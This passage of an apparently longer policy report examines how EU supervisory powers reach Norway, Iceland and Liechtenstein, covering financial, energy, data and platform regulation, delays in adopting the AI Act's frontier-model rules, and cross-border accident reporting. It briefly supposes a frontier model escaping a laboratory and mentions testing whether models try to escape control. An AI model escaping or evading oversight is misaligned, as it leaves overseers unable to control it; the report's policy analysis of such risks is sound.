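A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and profits if the price has dropped when it buys them back. At the start of 2020, EU rules required investors to tell the national supervisor when their net short position in a company reached 0.2% of its share capital. In March, as the pandemic drove share prices down, ESMA and the EFTA Surveillance Authority lowered the threshold to 0.1%. An investor who was short 150,000 of a company's 100 million shares now had to report it.

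The decision by the EFTA Surveillance Authority (2020) records how this happened in the three countries:

1. On Sunday 15 March, the EFTA Surveillance Authority told the three national financial supervisors what it intended to do and asked for their technical advice. It gave them less than 24 hours' notice, which the rules allow in urgent cases.
2. The supervisors sent their comments on Monday.
3. The Authority's three-member college adopted the decision the same day. ESMA also adopted its own decision for the EU that day, as Finanstilsynet's *Short sale* (2020) reports. (Finanstilsynet is Norway's financial supervisor.)
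4. The order took effect as soon as the Authority published it, and was valid for three months.

The college later renewed the order three times, and it expired in March 2021. Parliaments and diplomats had needed six years to set up the procedure, which then took two days to carry out. That speed would matter if an AI model had to come off the market quickly.

It is harder to tell how far the EFTA Surveillance Authority used its own judgment. Its decision mentions cooperation with ESMA but no ESMA draft, and some of the market data in the annex came from ESMA. According to the annex, the main eurozone share index had fallen by 20% in a week and Norwegian shares by 17%, but Icelandic shares by only 4%. A supervisor looking only at Iceland might have waited. But ESMA's order also covered EU members with small losses, such as Slovakia, and one threshold for the whole market is easier for investors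 to follow.

### How often the power has been used

The first decision of this kind came in July 2018, when the EFTA Surveillance Authority registered Nordic Credit Rating, a company in Oslo with a branch in Stockholm. According to ESMA's *Nordic Credit Rating AS registered as credit rating agency* (2018), the decision followed an ESMA draft and took effect a week later. Banks and insurers could then use the company's ratings to meet regulatory requirements.

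No one seems to have published a count of such decisions in finance. The registration and the four short-selling decisions make five, but the true number may be higher. Such decisions are much more common in energy. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 13 decisions on Norway's electricity market in 2025.

No refusal or amendment of a draft has become public either. *ESA som tilsynsmyndigheit av finansielle teneste i den indre marknad* reports that its author asked to see the draft behind the 2018 registration, to compare it with the final decision and find out how long the EFTA Surveillance Authority had spent on it. ESMA, the Authority and Finanstilsynet refused, saying the draft was internal correspondence.

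The rules are ambiguous about whether the EFTA Surveillance Authority must follow an EU agency's draft decision. When the Norwegian government asked parliament to approve the system in 2016, it explained that a draft does not bind the Authority, which is free in principle to adopt nothing. But it also described an underlying assumption that the Authority would soon adopt an identical or nearly identical decision. The treaty text requires the Authority to act "without undue delay" on receiving a draft. The article's author thinks the Authority is allowed to make no decision, but is less sure that it is allowed to make one with different content.

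### Electricity, personal data and online platforms

EU laws in other fields give their central bodies different powers, and the EEA has dealt with them in different ways.

| Field | EU body | Who makes the decision binding in the EEA EFTA states | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | ESMA and two other agencies | EFTA Surveillance Authority | A firm or the national supervisor |
| Electricity | ACER | EFTA Surveillance Authority | The national energy regulator |
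| Personal data | European Data Protection Board | The Board itself | The national data protection authority |
| Largest online platforms | European Commission | Not yet in force in the EEA | The platform company, under EU law |

#### Electricity

The rules on ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, came with the Third Energy Package, a set of EU laws from 2009 that has applied in the EEA since 2019. ACER drafts the decision, and the EFTA Surveillance Authority consults Norway's energy regulator, RME, before addressing the decision to it. RME then approves the decision and makes sure that companies in Norway apply it. A Norwegian grid operator therefore receives its orders from a Norwegian regulator, although RME has little choice about their content.

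Most of the 2025 decisions concerned methods for running the common electricity market, such as those for day-ahead trading and for balancing supply and demand. Coupled markets need common methods, so it would make little sense for the EFTA Surveillance Authority to rewrite them for Norway.

#### Personal data

Under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, decisions of the European Data Protection Board bind the data protection authorities of the three EFTA states directly, without the EFTA Surveillance Authority's signature. The Board brings together national data protection authorities and can settle disputes between them. The EFTA states' authorities take part but cannot vote. After the Board decides, the national authority applies the decision to the company.

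Norway used this system against Meta in 2023. In July its data protection authority temporarily banned the company from targeting advertisements at people in Norway by tracking their behaviour on Facebook and Instagram without valid consent. From August it fined Meta a million kroner a day for ignoring the ban. Meta's European headquarters are in Ireland, so the Irish authority was responsible for any lasting order. Norway asked the European Data Protection Board to intervene, and in October the Board instructed the Irish authority to ban the practice throughout the EEA.

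A country without a vote had obtained an order that protected people in all 30 EEA states. Sharing a procedure with the EU can evidently give a small neighbour more power over a large company than it would have alone. The same could be true of AI if a neighbour's regulator could ask for action against a developer based in the EU.

#### Online platforms

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on illegal content and other risks online, is the closest of these laws to the AI Act. The Commission supervises platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU directly, rather than through national authorities, and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

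The EU has applied the whole law since February 2024. From July to October 2025, Norway consulted the public on a bill to apply the law, and it hoped to have it in force by summer 2026, according to the law firm Schjødt. In late May 2026 the EEA Council was still calling for the law to be added to the EEA Agreement, together with the AI Act. That month Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, called this a priority and promised to have the rules in place as soon as possible, according to Stortinget.

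The finance model would not fit the Digital Services Act very well. It makes the EFTA Surveillance Authority responsible for firms established in the three countries, but the largest platforms have their European headquarters elsewhere, often in Ireland. Norway needs to know whether a Commission decision against a company in Dublin also protects the company's users in Bergen.

Competition law may offer a better precedent. Under the EEA's "one-stop shop", either the Commission or the EFTA Surveillance Authority handles a case, and most merger cases go to the Commission. A similar rule for platforms would be simple, but it would require the three states to accept decisions by an EU institution.

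### What the Norwegian constitution allows

Article 115 of the Norwegian constitution requires a three-quarters majority to transfer state power to an international organisation, with at least two-thirds of the members present. If all 169 members of the Storting attend, 43 can block a transfer. Article 26 covers consent to important treaties in general and requires only a simple majority. Governments have also used Article 26 for transfers of power that they considered "lite inngripende", roughly "not very intrusive". The constitution contains no such exception, so opponents of closer ties with the EU have challenged this practice.

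Norway joined the EU's financial supervision system under Article 115 of its constitution, which requires a three-quarters majority of those voting in the Storting. For the Third Energy Package in March 2018, the government instead relied on Article 26, and the Storting approved the package by 72 votes to 43. Article 115 would have required 87 votes in favour. Nei til EU, the main Norwegian campaign against EU membership, sued the state, arguing that the vote was unconstitutional.

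Before that case was decided, the Storting asked the Supreme Court for its opinion on another set of EU laws, the fourth railway package, which lets the EU's railway agency issue safety certificates and approve trains for use in Norway. In March 2021 the Court advised that the transfer of powers was modest enough for a simple majority. It took the same view of the energy package in October 2023, and Nei til EU lost. The powers over the electricity market were narrow and largely technical, and the decisions went to a Norwegian regulator.

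The two rulings make it easier for Norway to accept further transfers. In March 2026, for example, the Norwegian government sent the Storting a bill on a 2013 EU regulation on state aid (public subsidies to companies). The regulation would allow the EFTA Surveillance Authority to demand information from companies and fine those that do not supply it. According to Nei til EU, the government's lawyers cited both rulings as the reason they had changed their minds about what the constitution permits.

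Nei til EU finds this unconvincing. It points to the cost for small firms and municipalities, which would have to collect the information and then contest any fine in Luxembourg. It also objects that Norway loses its sovereignty bit by bit. This objection is serious, because transfers that each look modest can add up to a large one. A simple majority still leaves the decision with elected politicians, who can refuse, but the three-quarters rule exists to protect a large minority, and it can't do that if the government can divide a major transfer into small parts.

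Neither ruling settles how the Court would treat a power to withdraw a product from the market or fine its maker a share of worldwide turnover. The AI Office's powers over developers would raise that question next.

### The coalition break-up of January 2025

The most dramatic conflict over EU energy law led the Centre Party to leave Norway's government on 30 January 2025. The three directives in dispute had little to do with the transfer of power, since they set targets and standards for Norway to carry out itself and did not give ACER authority over Norwegian companies. But the Centre Party opposed any further EU energy law.

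Prime Minister Støre continued with a Labour minority government and appointed Jens Stoltenberg, the former head of NATO, as finance minister. Labour won the election that September, while the Centre Party fell from 13.5% of the vote to 5.6%. The Centre Party had already lost much of its support while in government, so the result is poor evidence of what voters thought of EU energy law.

The opponents of EU energy law had now lost in the Supreme Court, in the cabinet and at the polls. They still got much of what they wanted, because Labour adopted the three directives but postponed the remaining electricity laws, including the updated regulation on ACER. A government can decide that a law isn't worth the political trouble even when the constitution allows it and parliament has the votes to pass it. At the EEA Council in November 2025, the EU's representatives welcomed the three directives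 and asked for the remaining laws.

### Does the EFTA Surveillance Authority only copy?

Critics call the arrangement a "copy/paste" model. They argue that if ESMA writes the decision and the EFTA Surveillance Authority signs it, ESMA is in effect governing Norwegian firms and the two-pillar system is a façade. The strongest support for this view comes from the Norwegian government, which told parliament that building up comparable expertise on the EFTA side was neither appropriate nor realistic. At the end of 2025 the EFTA Surveillance Authority had 90 staff for all its work, which ranges from state aid to animal feed inspections.

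The EFTA Surveillance Authority acts more independently in fields where it has its own experts. In 2020 it fined the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor €112 million for abusing its market position, after its own investigation, and the EFTA Court later upheld the fine. Formal independence seems to make little difference without staff who can tell whether an EU agency's draft is wrong.

Defenders of the model can reply that the EFTA Surveillance Authority's signature has legal consequences even if the text is a copy of ESMA's draft. It makes a body that Norway belongs to responsible for the decision, which is what allowed the Storting to use Article 115. It also lets the firm challenge the decision in the EFTA Court, where the Authority would have to defend ESMA's reasoning as its own, and this gives the Authority a reason to read the draft carefully. Copying is also partly the purpose of the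 system. If the Authority often departed from ESMA's drafts, a rating agency in Oslo would face different rules from one in Stockholm, although both sell to the same banks.

The reply is convincing on the legal form but much less so on the claim that decisions are reviewed locally. The known decisions in finance were easy, because Nordic Credit Rating had asked to be registered, and in March 2020 supervisors across Europe were worried about the same falling prices. A real test would be a large fine that a Norwegian company and its government both considered unjust. The EFTA Surveillance Authority would then have to choose between ESMA's experts and Norway, which provides 89% of the Authority's funding.

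The criticism is hard to answer because the drafts are secret. Outsiders can't know whether the EFTA Surveillance Authority has ever improved one, so firms have to take its independence on trust. The Norwegian article argues that the drafts should be public. An AI treaty could, from the start, require the EU body to publish its draft once the decision has taken effect, removing only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

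## The AI Act in the EEA: the first attempt to carry frontier AI rules to non-members

Like the EU's financial supervision laws, the AI Act is difficult to bring into the EEA Agreement because it lets an EU body give orders to individual companies. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have not yet done so. The Norwegian government has wanted the Act from the start, whereas Norway's dispute with the EU over electricity is about whether it wants the laws at all. In 2024 Norway's digital ministry judged the Act acceptable and promised to implement it quickly, so that Norwegian companies would follow the same rules as the rest of the single market. The Act is therefore a fairly good test of how fast the EEA can adopt frontier AI rules when Norway, the largest of the three states, isn't resisting.

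### From the first proposal to a missed deadline

When the European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, it did not label it as relevant to the EEA. Norway still sent the Commission its position during the public consultation that followed. The Council added the label in its negotiating position of 6 December 2022, and in autumn 2023 a Norwegian government working group agreed that the law belonged in the EEA. This history comes from the ministry's note, last updated in December 2024, the main part of Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*.

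The Commission's omission is odd, because the Act rests largely on the EU's power to harmonise rules for the single market, and the EEA Agreement exists to extend those rules. Some parts of the Act fall outside the agreement, which does not cover police cooperation, border control, or foreign and security policy. The ministry considered the law enforcement provisions to be outside it in principle, and planned to examine whether they applied to Norway through the Schengen rules on open borders instead. These exceptions do not include the duties of frontier developers.

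In 2024 the ministry asked a government agency to recommend who should enforce the Act in Norway. The result was DFØ's *Governance structure for the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which the agency prepared with the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency. The ministry then sent a draft AI law to public consultation on 30 June 2025, with replies due by 30 September. The draft is a short act that makes the EU regulation apply as Norwegian law. The same consultation asked whether Norway should ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, and NIM's *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025) supported both. (NIM is Norway's national human rights institution.)

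The government planned to have the law in force from late summer 2026 but missed that date. In August, then digital minister Karianne Tung told the news agency NTB that the government hoped to present a bill in spring 2027. According to Estep (2026), in *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter*, Tung added that progress depended on negotiating the necessary adaptations with the EU.

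By then the EU had also amended the law. The July 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, and simplified the paperwork for smaller companies (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The ministry opened a consultation on these changes on 30 October, sixteen months after the first consultation began. Tung's successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, presented the changes as helping businesses through simpler requirements and more opportunities to test new products (Teige, *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway*, 2026).

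A third text, the Commission's rules on evaluating general-purpose models and fining their developers, entered into force on 10 August. The three states will need equivalent rules for anyone to enforce the frontier duties there. Each change adds another text to assess, and a government may wait a long time for the law to settle.

#### Iceland and Liechtenstein

Norway cannot bring the Act into the EEA Agreement alone, because it must take a common position with Iceland and Liechtenstein in the EEA Joint Committee. The three states seem to agree on the aim, since their foreign ministers sit on the EEA Council, which called in May 2026 for the Act to become part of the agreement. But an editors' comment in Europalov's *Kunstig intelligens, komiteen for (C129100)*, an entry on the committee that assists the Commission with the Act, says that the Act's EEA relevance is unsettled and that the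 three states are still assessing it. Norway's working group had answered that question for Norway in 2023, so a common answer evidently takes longer, even on a law that the ministers want.

### The powers that cannot simply be copied

Norway must take over an EU regulation "as such", so any changes must be in the adaptation text that the Joint Committee adopts. This works well for most of the AI Act. For example, a ban on manipulative AI systems can mean the same in Norway as in Denmark, with a Norwegian authority enforcing it.

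The frontier rules are different because Articles 88 to 93 give the Commission, acting through the AI Office, exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models. If Norway copied these articles unchanged, its law would name an EU institution as the sole supervisor of a developer in Trondheim. If it left them out, the developer would have duties that nobody could enforce. The ministry concluded in its note that the articles require adaptation text.

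The ministry reached the same conclusion about Article 75, which applies when one company makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, such as a chatbot. The Act lets an EU body supervise these systems too, and the ministry regarded this as a transfer of authority. In its note, the ministry named the AI Board, a committee of national representatives, but the Act gives the power to the AI Office. After the ministry wrote its note, the Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 to centralise this supervision further, which has made it harder to settle who acts in Norway.

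Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority, which informs the Commission. Norway can easily name its own authority for this. Frontier developers, however, report directly to the AI Office, so the adaptation text would have to decide whether a developer in Norway reports to the AI Office, an EFTA body or both.

### Who could supervise a frontier developer in Norway

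One option is to follow the financial supervision model. The AI Office would draft a decision, and the EFTA Surveillance Authority would adopt it and address it to the developer. The EU and the Storting have already approved this arrangement in finance, and the developer could appeal to the EFTA Court.

In mid-2024 the Norwegian copyright organisation Kopinor asked Christian Bendiksen, a lawyer at the firm Bull & Co, which body Norwegians would deal with under the Act. In Kopinor's *AI Act*, he said the answer was complicated, but he expected references to the Commission to mean the EFTA Surveillance Authority in principle. He doubted that the EFTA states would build a counterpart to the AI Office, so he thought the AI Office's reading of the law would in practice matter greatly in Norway too. He also expected Norway's national regulator to get observer status or something similar in the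 EU's AI bodies.

Bendiksen's doubt seems justified. The EFTA Surveillance Authority has few staff, and even the AI Office has few of the specialists needed to evaluate a frontier model. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) explains that the Commission's procedure also involves selecting independent experts, managing access to the case file and protecting confidential information. Repeating all of this in Brussels for three small countries would be wasteful. It would be more sensible for the AI Office to do the technical work and the EFTA Surveillance Authority to issue the order, although this would invite the "copy/paste" criticism that the same arrangement already attracts in finance.

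As with online platforms, the arrangement used for finance would need to cover foreign companies, since the leading frontier developers are American or Chinese. If the Commission ordered a Californian company to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU, the EFTA Surveillance Authority would need the power to issue a matching order, even if the company had no office in Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The Authority could act quickly, as it did on short selling in 2020, but only if the adaptation text had already given it that power.

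The Commission could instead supervise developers in all 30 EEA states directly. One supervisor would examine each model once, with no gap between an order for Paris and an order for Oslo. This is the simplest solution for the companies but constitutionally the hardest for Norway, because its clause on transferring state power covers only organisations that Norway belongs to or is joining. The government would have to argue that a power to recall a product and fine its maker 3% of worldwide turnover is a modest transfer, which is much less plausible than it was for railway certificates.

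A national authority could also do the work. The draft law makes the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom) the coordinator of AI supervision. In its reply to the consultation, Nkom (2025) expected national supervision to concentrate on high-risk systems and to reach general-purpose models only indirectly. Its example was a company that adapts a language model such as ChatGPT for one of the Act's high-risk uses and so takes on the duties for high-risk systems. Nkom would examine the company's product, while another body would remain responsible for supervising the developer of the underlying model.

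Nkom could be given more power, but it would then need experts who can test whether a frontier model helps with weapons or tries to escape control. Iceland and Liechtenstein would need such experts too. The three authorities might also interpret the Act differently, and the EU made the Commission's power exclusive partly to avoid that problem among the 27 member states. A middle option, modelled on data protection law, would be for an EU body to decide and Nkom to carry out the decision.

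#### What governments and consultation replies favour

The ministry's note calls for adaptation text but does not propose a supervisor for frontier models. Tung's remark in August 2026 shows that negotiations on the adaptations were still open.

The consultation replies mostly deal instead with which Norwegian authority should supervise high-risk systems. Datatilsynet, the data protection authority, wanted Norway to adopt the whole Act, including the parts that EEA rules do not cover, so that people in Norway would be as well protected as those in the EU. It also asked for clearer rules on jurisdiction, fines and oversight bodies, according to MLex's *Norway’s DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* (2025). Biometric Update's *Norway’s data privacy watchdog seeks ban on remote biometric identification* reports that Datatilsynet hoped to become one of the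 Act's market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check AI systems on sale or in use.

This is an argument for adopting as much of the Act as possible, but not for a national supervisor for frontier models. On its own, Norway can ban biometric identification but cannot oblige the AI Office to share an evaluation or include a Norwegian developer in its work.

On the evidence so far, the finance model is the most likely outcome, because all sides know it and it avoids the constitutional problem of direct Commission orders. It would be a reasonable choice as long as it also covers foreign developers. But no government has publicly committed to it.

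### What applies in the meantime

Norwegian companies already have to follow the Act if their AI systems are for use in the EU. A company in Bergen that sells recruitment software to Danish employers will have to meet the high-risk requirements when they take effect there. If the company sells only to Norwegian employers, the Act does not apply to it. It also does not apply to a Norwegian developer of general-purpose models with no customers or users in the EU.

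Norwegian providers that sell in the EU also have a small disadvantage. The Act still treats Norway as a third country, so a Norwegian provider of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the Union, just like an American one. Bringing the Act into the EEA should remove this duty. Certification is another practical reason to hurry. Some high-risk products need approval from an independent assessment body, and Norwegian bodies can expect recognition across the single market only once the Act is part of the EEA Agreement.

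Tung denied that the delay made AI a free-for-all in Norway, saying that data protection, criminal and copyright law still apply to its development and use. Existing law does cover many everyday uses. An employer whose software sorts applicants unfairly, for example, has duties under it. But Tung's answer is inadequate for frontier models, because none of the laws Tung named requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release or to notify anyone that a training run has passed 10^25 operations.

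Norway's government has started other work that may address these risks. In October 2026 it was preparing a new AI safety strategy while researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats (Urke, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*, 2026). The following month, the digital ministry appointed an expert group to quickly assess what AI means for Norway's fundamental security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026).

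Norway could act on such advice faster than the Joint Committee makes decisions. But security policy is outside the EEA Agreement, so the EFTA Surveillance Authority could not monitor what Norway did, and the EU would have no duty to cooperate. There is also a risk that governments come to treat the most dangerous models as a national security matter and keep them out of the common system.

### The data centres at Narvik and in Iceland

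No company in the three states is among the leading frontier developers, but Norway and Iceland can offer computing power because they have a cool climate and plenty of renewable electricity.

The largest project is near Narvik, in northern Norway. In July 2025 OpenAI, the British data centre company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial investor Aker announced Stargate Norway there. Nscale and Aker were to own the site jointly, with OpenAI as an early customer. The partners planned for 230 megawatts at first, with room for another 290, and for 100,000 Nvidia processors by the end of 2026. That September, Microsoft agreed to pay about $6.2 billion over five years for computing capacity at Narvik. Iceland's data centres, run by companies such as atNorth and Verne, are smaller, but some also host AI work.

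A site of the planned size could train a frontier model in days. If each of the 100,000 processors sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier example, together they would perform 4 × 10^19 a second and reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. In practice, the operator may divide the processors among several customers, or customers may use them to run finished models instead of training new ones.

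The AI Act would change little at Narvik, even after it becomes part of the EEA Agreement, because its compute duties fall on developers, not on operators such as Nscale. Norway would have to go beyond EU law to impose a compute duty on operators.

Since January 2025, companies that run data centres in Norway have had to register with Nkom under the Electronic Communications Act. Nkom, which is due to coordinate AI supervision, therefore already knows who operates the country's large sites, but it does not learn from registration what customers are training there.

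Nkom also warned of a legal vacuum offshore, where companies could use high-risk AI without the safety requirements that apply on land. Norway has only limited rights over its continental shelf, the seabed beyond its territorial waters, and its laws apply there only where parliament extends them. Nkom was thinking mainly of energy production, but the same question would arise for a data centre at sea, and the neighbours should settle it before anybody builds one.

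### Objections from industry

Norwegian industry objects mainly to how the government wants to organise supervision. TEK Norge, the technology industry association, supported the draft law's aims in its *Høringssvar* (2025) but asked for one central supervisor and warned against fragmentation. The draft divides supervision by sector. Datatilsynet would oversee uses in policing, migration and the courts, the financial supervisor would oversee financial institutions, and existing product regulators would handle AI in lifts, toys and medical devices. Nkom would take most of the remaining high-risk uses.

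Nkom partly shared the concern. It doubted that Norway could build up specialised legal and technical knowledge in many authorities, which might compete for the same few experts. It also expected coordination to be difficult if the sector authorities lacked the staff or expertise for their own supervision. But it accepted that an established regulator knows its industry and has its trust. It was open to more centralisation, especially at the start, if the other authorities wanted it too.

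In *Utkast til ny lov om kunstig intelligens (KI-loven)* (2025), Norway's trade ministry (Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet) had no comments on the draft AI law but asked for a thorough assessment of its effects on companies.

The government has responded mainly by offering companies help and simpler rules. In June 2026 it launched KI Norge, a national centre that advises companies and will include a sandbox, a supervised setting in which they can develop and test AI systems. Micaelsen has also promised simpler requirements and more testing. Nkom intends to concentrate on guidance before it turns to fines.

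These answers are sensible for a company that makes medical software, but they have little to do with frontier models. The objection about fragmentation hardly applies there, because Norway does not have many authorities competing to supervise frontier developers. The negotiators have not yet given that job to anyone.

### How long the delay will be

The frontier duties began to apply in the EU on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Norway's original plan, its law would have taken effect about a year after the duties began to apply and weeks after the Commission could enforce them.

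If the government presents its bill in early spring 2027, the Storting might pass it before the summer break, and the law could apply from 1 July at the earliest. A bill presented in late spring would probably have to wait until autumn, making 1 January 2028 a more realistic date. The table shows the resulting delays, rounded to whole months.

| Start of the Norwegian law | After the duties began in the EU | After enforcement began in the EU |
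|---|---|---|
| Original plan, about 1 September 2026 | 13 months | 1 month |
| Bill passed before summer, 1 July 2027 | 23 months | 11 months |
| Bill passed in autumn, 1 January 2028 | 29 months | 17 months |

The later date is consistent with how long the Data Governance Act took. According to a document published by the Storting, that act also required new Norwegian legislation and the parliament's consent. The Joint Committee incorporated it into the EEA Agreement 27 months after it began to apply in the EU. The same interval would put a decision on the AI Act in November 2027. The AI Act could take longer, because it gives the Commission exclusive power over frontier models and the Data Governance Act had no similar provision.

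Norway might also pass its law before the negotiations end. Bendiksen thought in 2024 that politicians might want to do this to keep pace with the EU. An early law would work for the rules that national authorities enforce, but it could not give the EFTA Surveillance Authority new powers or oblige the AI Office to send that authority drafts. The frontier rules could therefore start later than the rest of the law.

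The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so Norway could still apply them nearly on time. The July amendments did not postpone the frontier duties, which had already begun, so the EU's neighbours are furthest behind on the rules for the most capable models.

The incidents of 2026 happened during this delay. If a model had escaped from a Norwegian laboratory with no users in the EU, the Act would not have required the developer to report the escape to the AI Office, Nkom or anyone else, however the dispute over the research exemption ends.

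## Reporting accidents across borders: power grids, aviation and nuclear safety

In other industries, duties to report accidents or help investigate them already extend to some of the EU's neighbours. If two aircraft nearly collide over Oslo, the pilots must report it under an EU regulation, because Norway has adopted the EU's aviation rules. Most grid operators in the Western Balkans belong to the European association ENTSO-E and take part in its investigations of blackouts. Several neighbours also belong to ECURIE, the EU's early warning system for radiological emergencies.

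| | Power grids | Aviation | Nuclear safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Grid operators | Pilots, engineers and other staff, then their employers | Governments |
| To whom | Other operators, through a shared status display | The national aviation authority or, for accidents, the investigation authority | The European Commission, which alerts the other members |
| How fast | In real time | 72 hours for each step; accidents without delay | Promptly, once a government decides to protect its population |
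| Who investigates | A panel of operators and regulators | An independent national authority | The country concerned |
| What stays confidential | Very little, but the panel does not judge liability | Reporters' names and individual reports | The alert messages; most radiation readings are public |
| What exposes silence | Neighbours' instruments | Other people's reports, inspections | Neighbours' radiation monitors |

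### The Western Balkans blackout of June 2024

On 21 June 2024, temperatures in much of south-eastern Europe passed 40 °C, and air conditioning made up about a third of electricity demand. At 12:09 a high-voltage line in Montenegro short-circuited because vegetation had grown too close to it. Twelve minutes later the same thing happened to a line between Albania and Greece. Safety devices then disconnected three overloaded lines within about half a minute, and the voltage collapsed. Bosnia and Herzegovina lost all its load, Albania 97%, Montenegro 72% and Croatia 26%, roughly 3,650 megawatts altogether. The operators restored supply by about four in the afternoon, according to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025).

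Grid operators are supposed to run the system so that it can survive the loss of any single line. After the first short circuit, the system no longer met this standard, but nobody noticed for twelve minutes. The operators' automatic checks covered too little of the neighbouring grids, and some operators had left foreign lines off the list of failures to simulate. The blackout was therefore partly caused by a failure to share information across borders.

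ENTSO-E's incident scale made an investigation automatic. The scale runs from 0 to 3, and an incident gets the top grade if one operator's area loses more than half its demand, or has no voltage at all for at least three minutes. An expert panel investigates any incident graded 2 or 3. ENTSO-E set up the panel and invited the EU's energy agency and the region's regulators to join, as ACER (2024) announced. The panel first met on 15 July, according to Agence Europe's *ENTSO-E and ACER investigating power cut in south-eastern continental Europe* (2024).

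The panel had 28 members, including representatives of the grid operators in all four affected countries. A Swiss and a Belgian engineer chaired it, and the Energy Community's Secretariat sent comments. Staff from Serbia's and Kosovo's grid operators were on the team that drafted the report while their governments were fighting a case over border capacity on the same grid, so the dispute evidently didn't prevent the engineers from working together on the accident.

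Agence Europe's *ENTSO-E publishes interim report on incident that occurred on electricity network* (2024) dates the interim report to 4 November 2024. The final report came out on 25 February 2025, eight months after the blackout. Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout* (2026) indicates that a panel of 49 took almost eleven months to publish its final report on the blackout of 28 April 2025 in those two countries. The Iberian case may have been harder to explain, but there is no sign that non-members waited longer for answers.

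The companies whose lines failed helped to investigate the failure, which is an obvious weakness of the panel. The report relies on unaudited data from those companies and avoids any judgement on liability. Even so, the panel said plainly in its main finding that the vegetation had not been trimmed as the operating limits required, because the risk had been underestimated. Leaving liability out probably made it easier for the operators to agree to that finding. But if one of them had withheld an embarrassing log, the panel would have had no power to obtain it.

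The panel made twelve recommendations, each with an owner, a priority and a deliverable. Seven are for all of ENTSO-E's members, including those in Germany and France. For example, every member should check how it controls vegetation near its lines. Only four are mainly for the affected operators. EU members thus learned from an accident that happened mostly outside the Union.

Follow-up is weaker. ENTSO-E notes that similar settings on the devices that disconnect overloaded lines were a main contributor to the January 2021 accident, when Europe's grid split in two. After that accident, operators also agreed on how much of their neighbours' grids they should be able to see. Three years later, the settings and limited visibility of neighbouring grids both contributed to a blackout. Another blackout followed in North Macedonia in May 2025. The Energy Community reports that ENTSO-E has since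 invited the Community's Secretariat into a working group that monitors whether operators carry out the recommendations from all three accidents. This gives the Secretariat, the non-members' own monitoring body, a way to press for action, though the group still can't force an operator to buy equipment.

### Aviation rules for accidents and near misses

The European Common Aviation Area is a treaty community for air transport. The treaty, signed in 2006, covers the EU, Norway, Iceland and six Western Balkan partners: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia. Opinion 1/00 concerned an earlier draft. As in electricity, partners are rewarded with market access, and a partner's airlines gain wider rights to fly within the area once the EU has checked that the country applies EU aviation law.

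A joint committee keeps the list of laws up to date. Moldova has a separate agreement of the same type, and the EU–Moldova Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2024* (2024) replaced the whole list of EU acts in a single article. The new list applied from the day the decision was adopted. This is simpler than in the EEA, which has to process each act separately, but the list can still go out of date if the committee seldom meets.

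Regulation 996/2010, one of two EU regulations on aviation accidents and reporting, covers accidents and serious incidents, including near collisions. Anyone involved must notify the national safety investigation authority without delay. The authority, which must be independent of airlines and regulators, has to investigate and should publish its report within a year if possible. Anyone who receives a recommendation from it has 90 days to explain what they are doing about it.

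The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) also requires reports on a much larger number of smaller events. It has applied to aviation professionals, organisations and EU members since November 2015, according to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014* lists the other main text in the field, a companion regulation that spells out what people must report, such as smoke in the cabin or a collision with a bird. Staff can report anything else voluntarily.

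An engineer in Podgorica who finds a dangerous crack has 72 hours to report it to the airline, which then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. The authority may therefore not hear of a crack found on Monday until Sunday. If the airline identifies a safety risk, it should send its first analysis within 30 days and normally its final one within three months.

People rarely report their own mistakes if they expect punishment. The regulation therefore bars employers from penalising staff for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or gross disregard of an obvious risk. Governments generally may not bring proceedings over unintended breaches that they learn of only through a report, although national criminal law still applies. One aim of the European Commission's (2012) proposal for the regulation was to ensure that authorities used reports only to improve safety.

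National authorities remove the reporters' names and send the data to the European Central Repository, a shared database. The database is especially useful to small countries. Montenegro might see one failure of a certain valve in ten years and dismiss it, while the database shows fifteen failures across Europe. The treaty's general rule is that references to EU members include the partner countries, so they should have both the duty to contribute data and the right to consult it.

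EASA also inspects the national authorities, checking how officials supervise airlines in practice as well as the text of the law. The welfare error in Norway went undiscovered for years partly because nobody checked NAV's practice in this way. If an authority does not correct a serious safety problem, other countries can stop recognising its certificates, which would halt some of its airlines' international business. This penalty follows from a technical finding and is much harsher than losing a vote in Vienna.

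There is little evidence that the Western Balkan partners comply. The European Commission (2021) evaluated the reporting regulation and found improvements in reporting and analysis, along with deficiencies and possible gaps, but its findings were mainly about the EU. EASA does not generally publish its inspection reports on individual countries. None of the partners' airlines was on the EU's list of banned carriers in 2025, which suggests that their supervision is at least adequate but doesn't show whether engineers report the defects they find.

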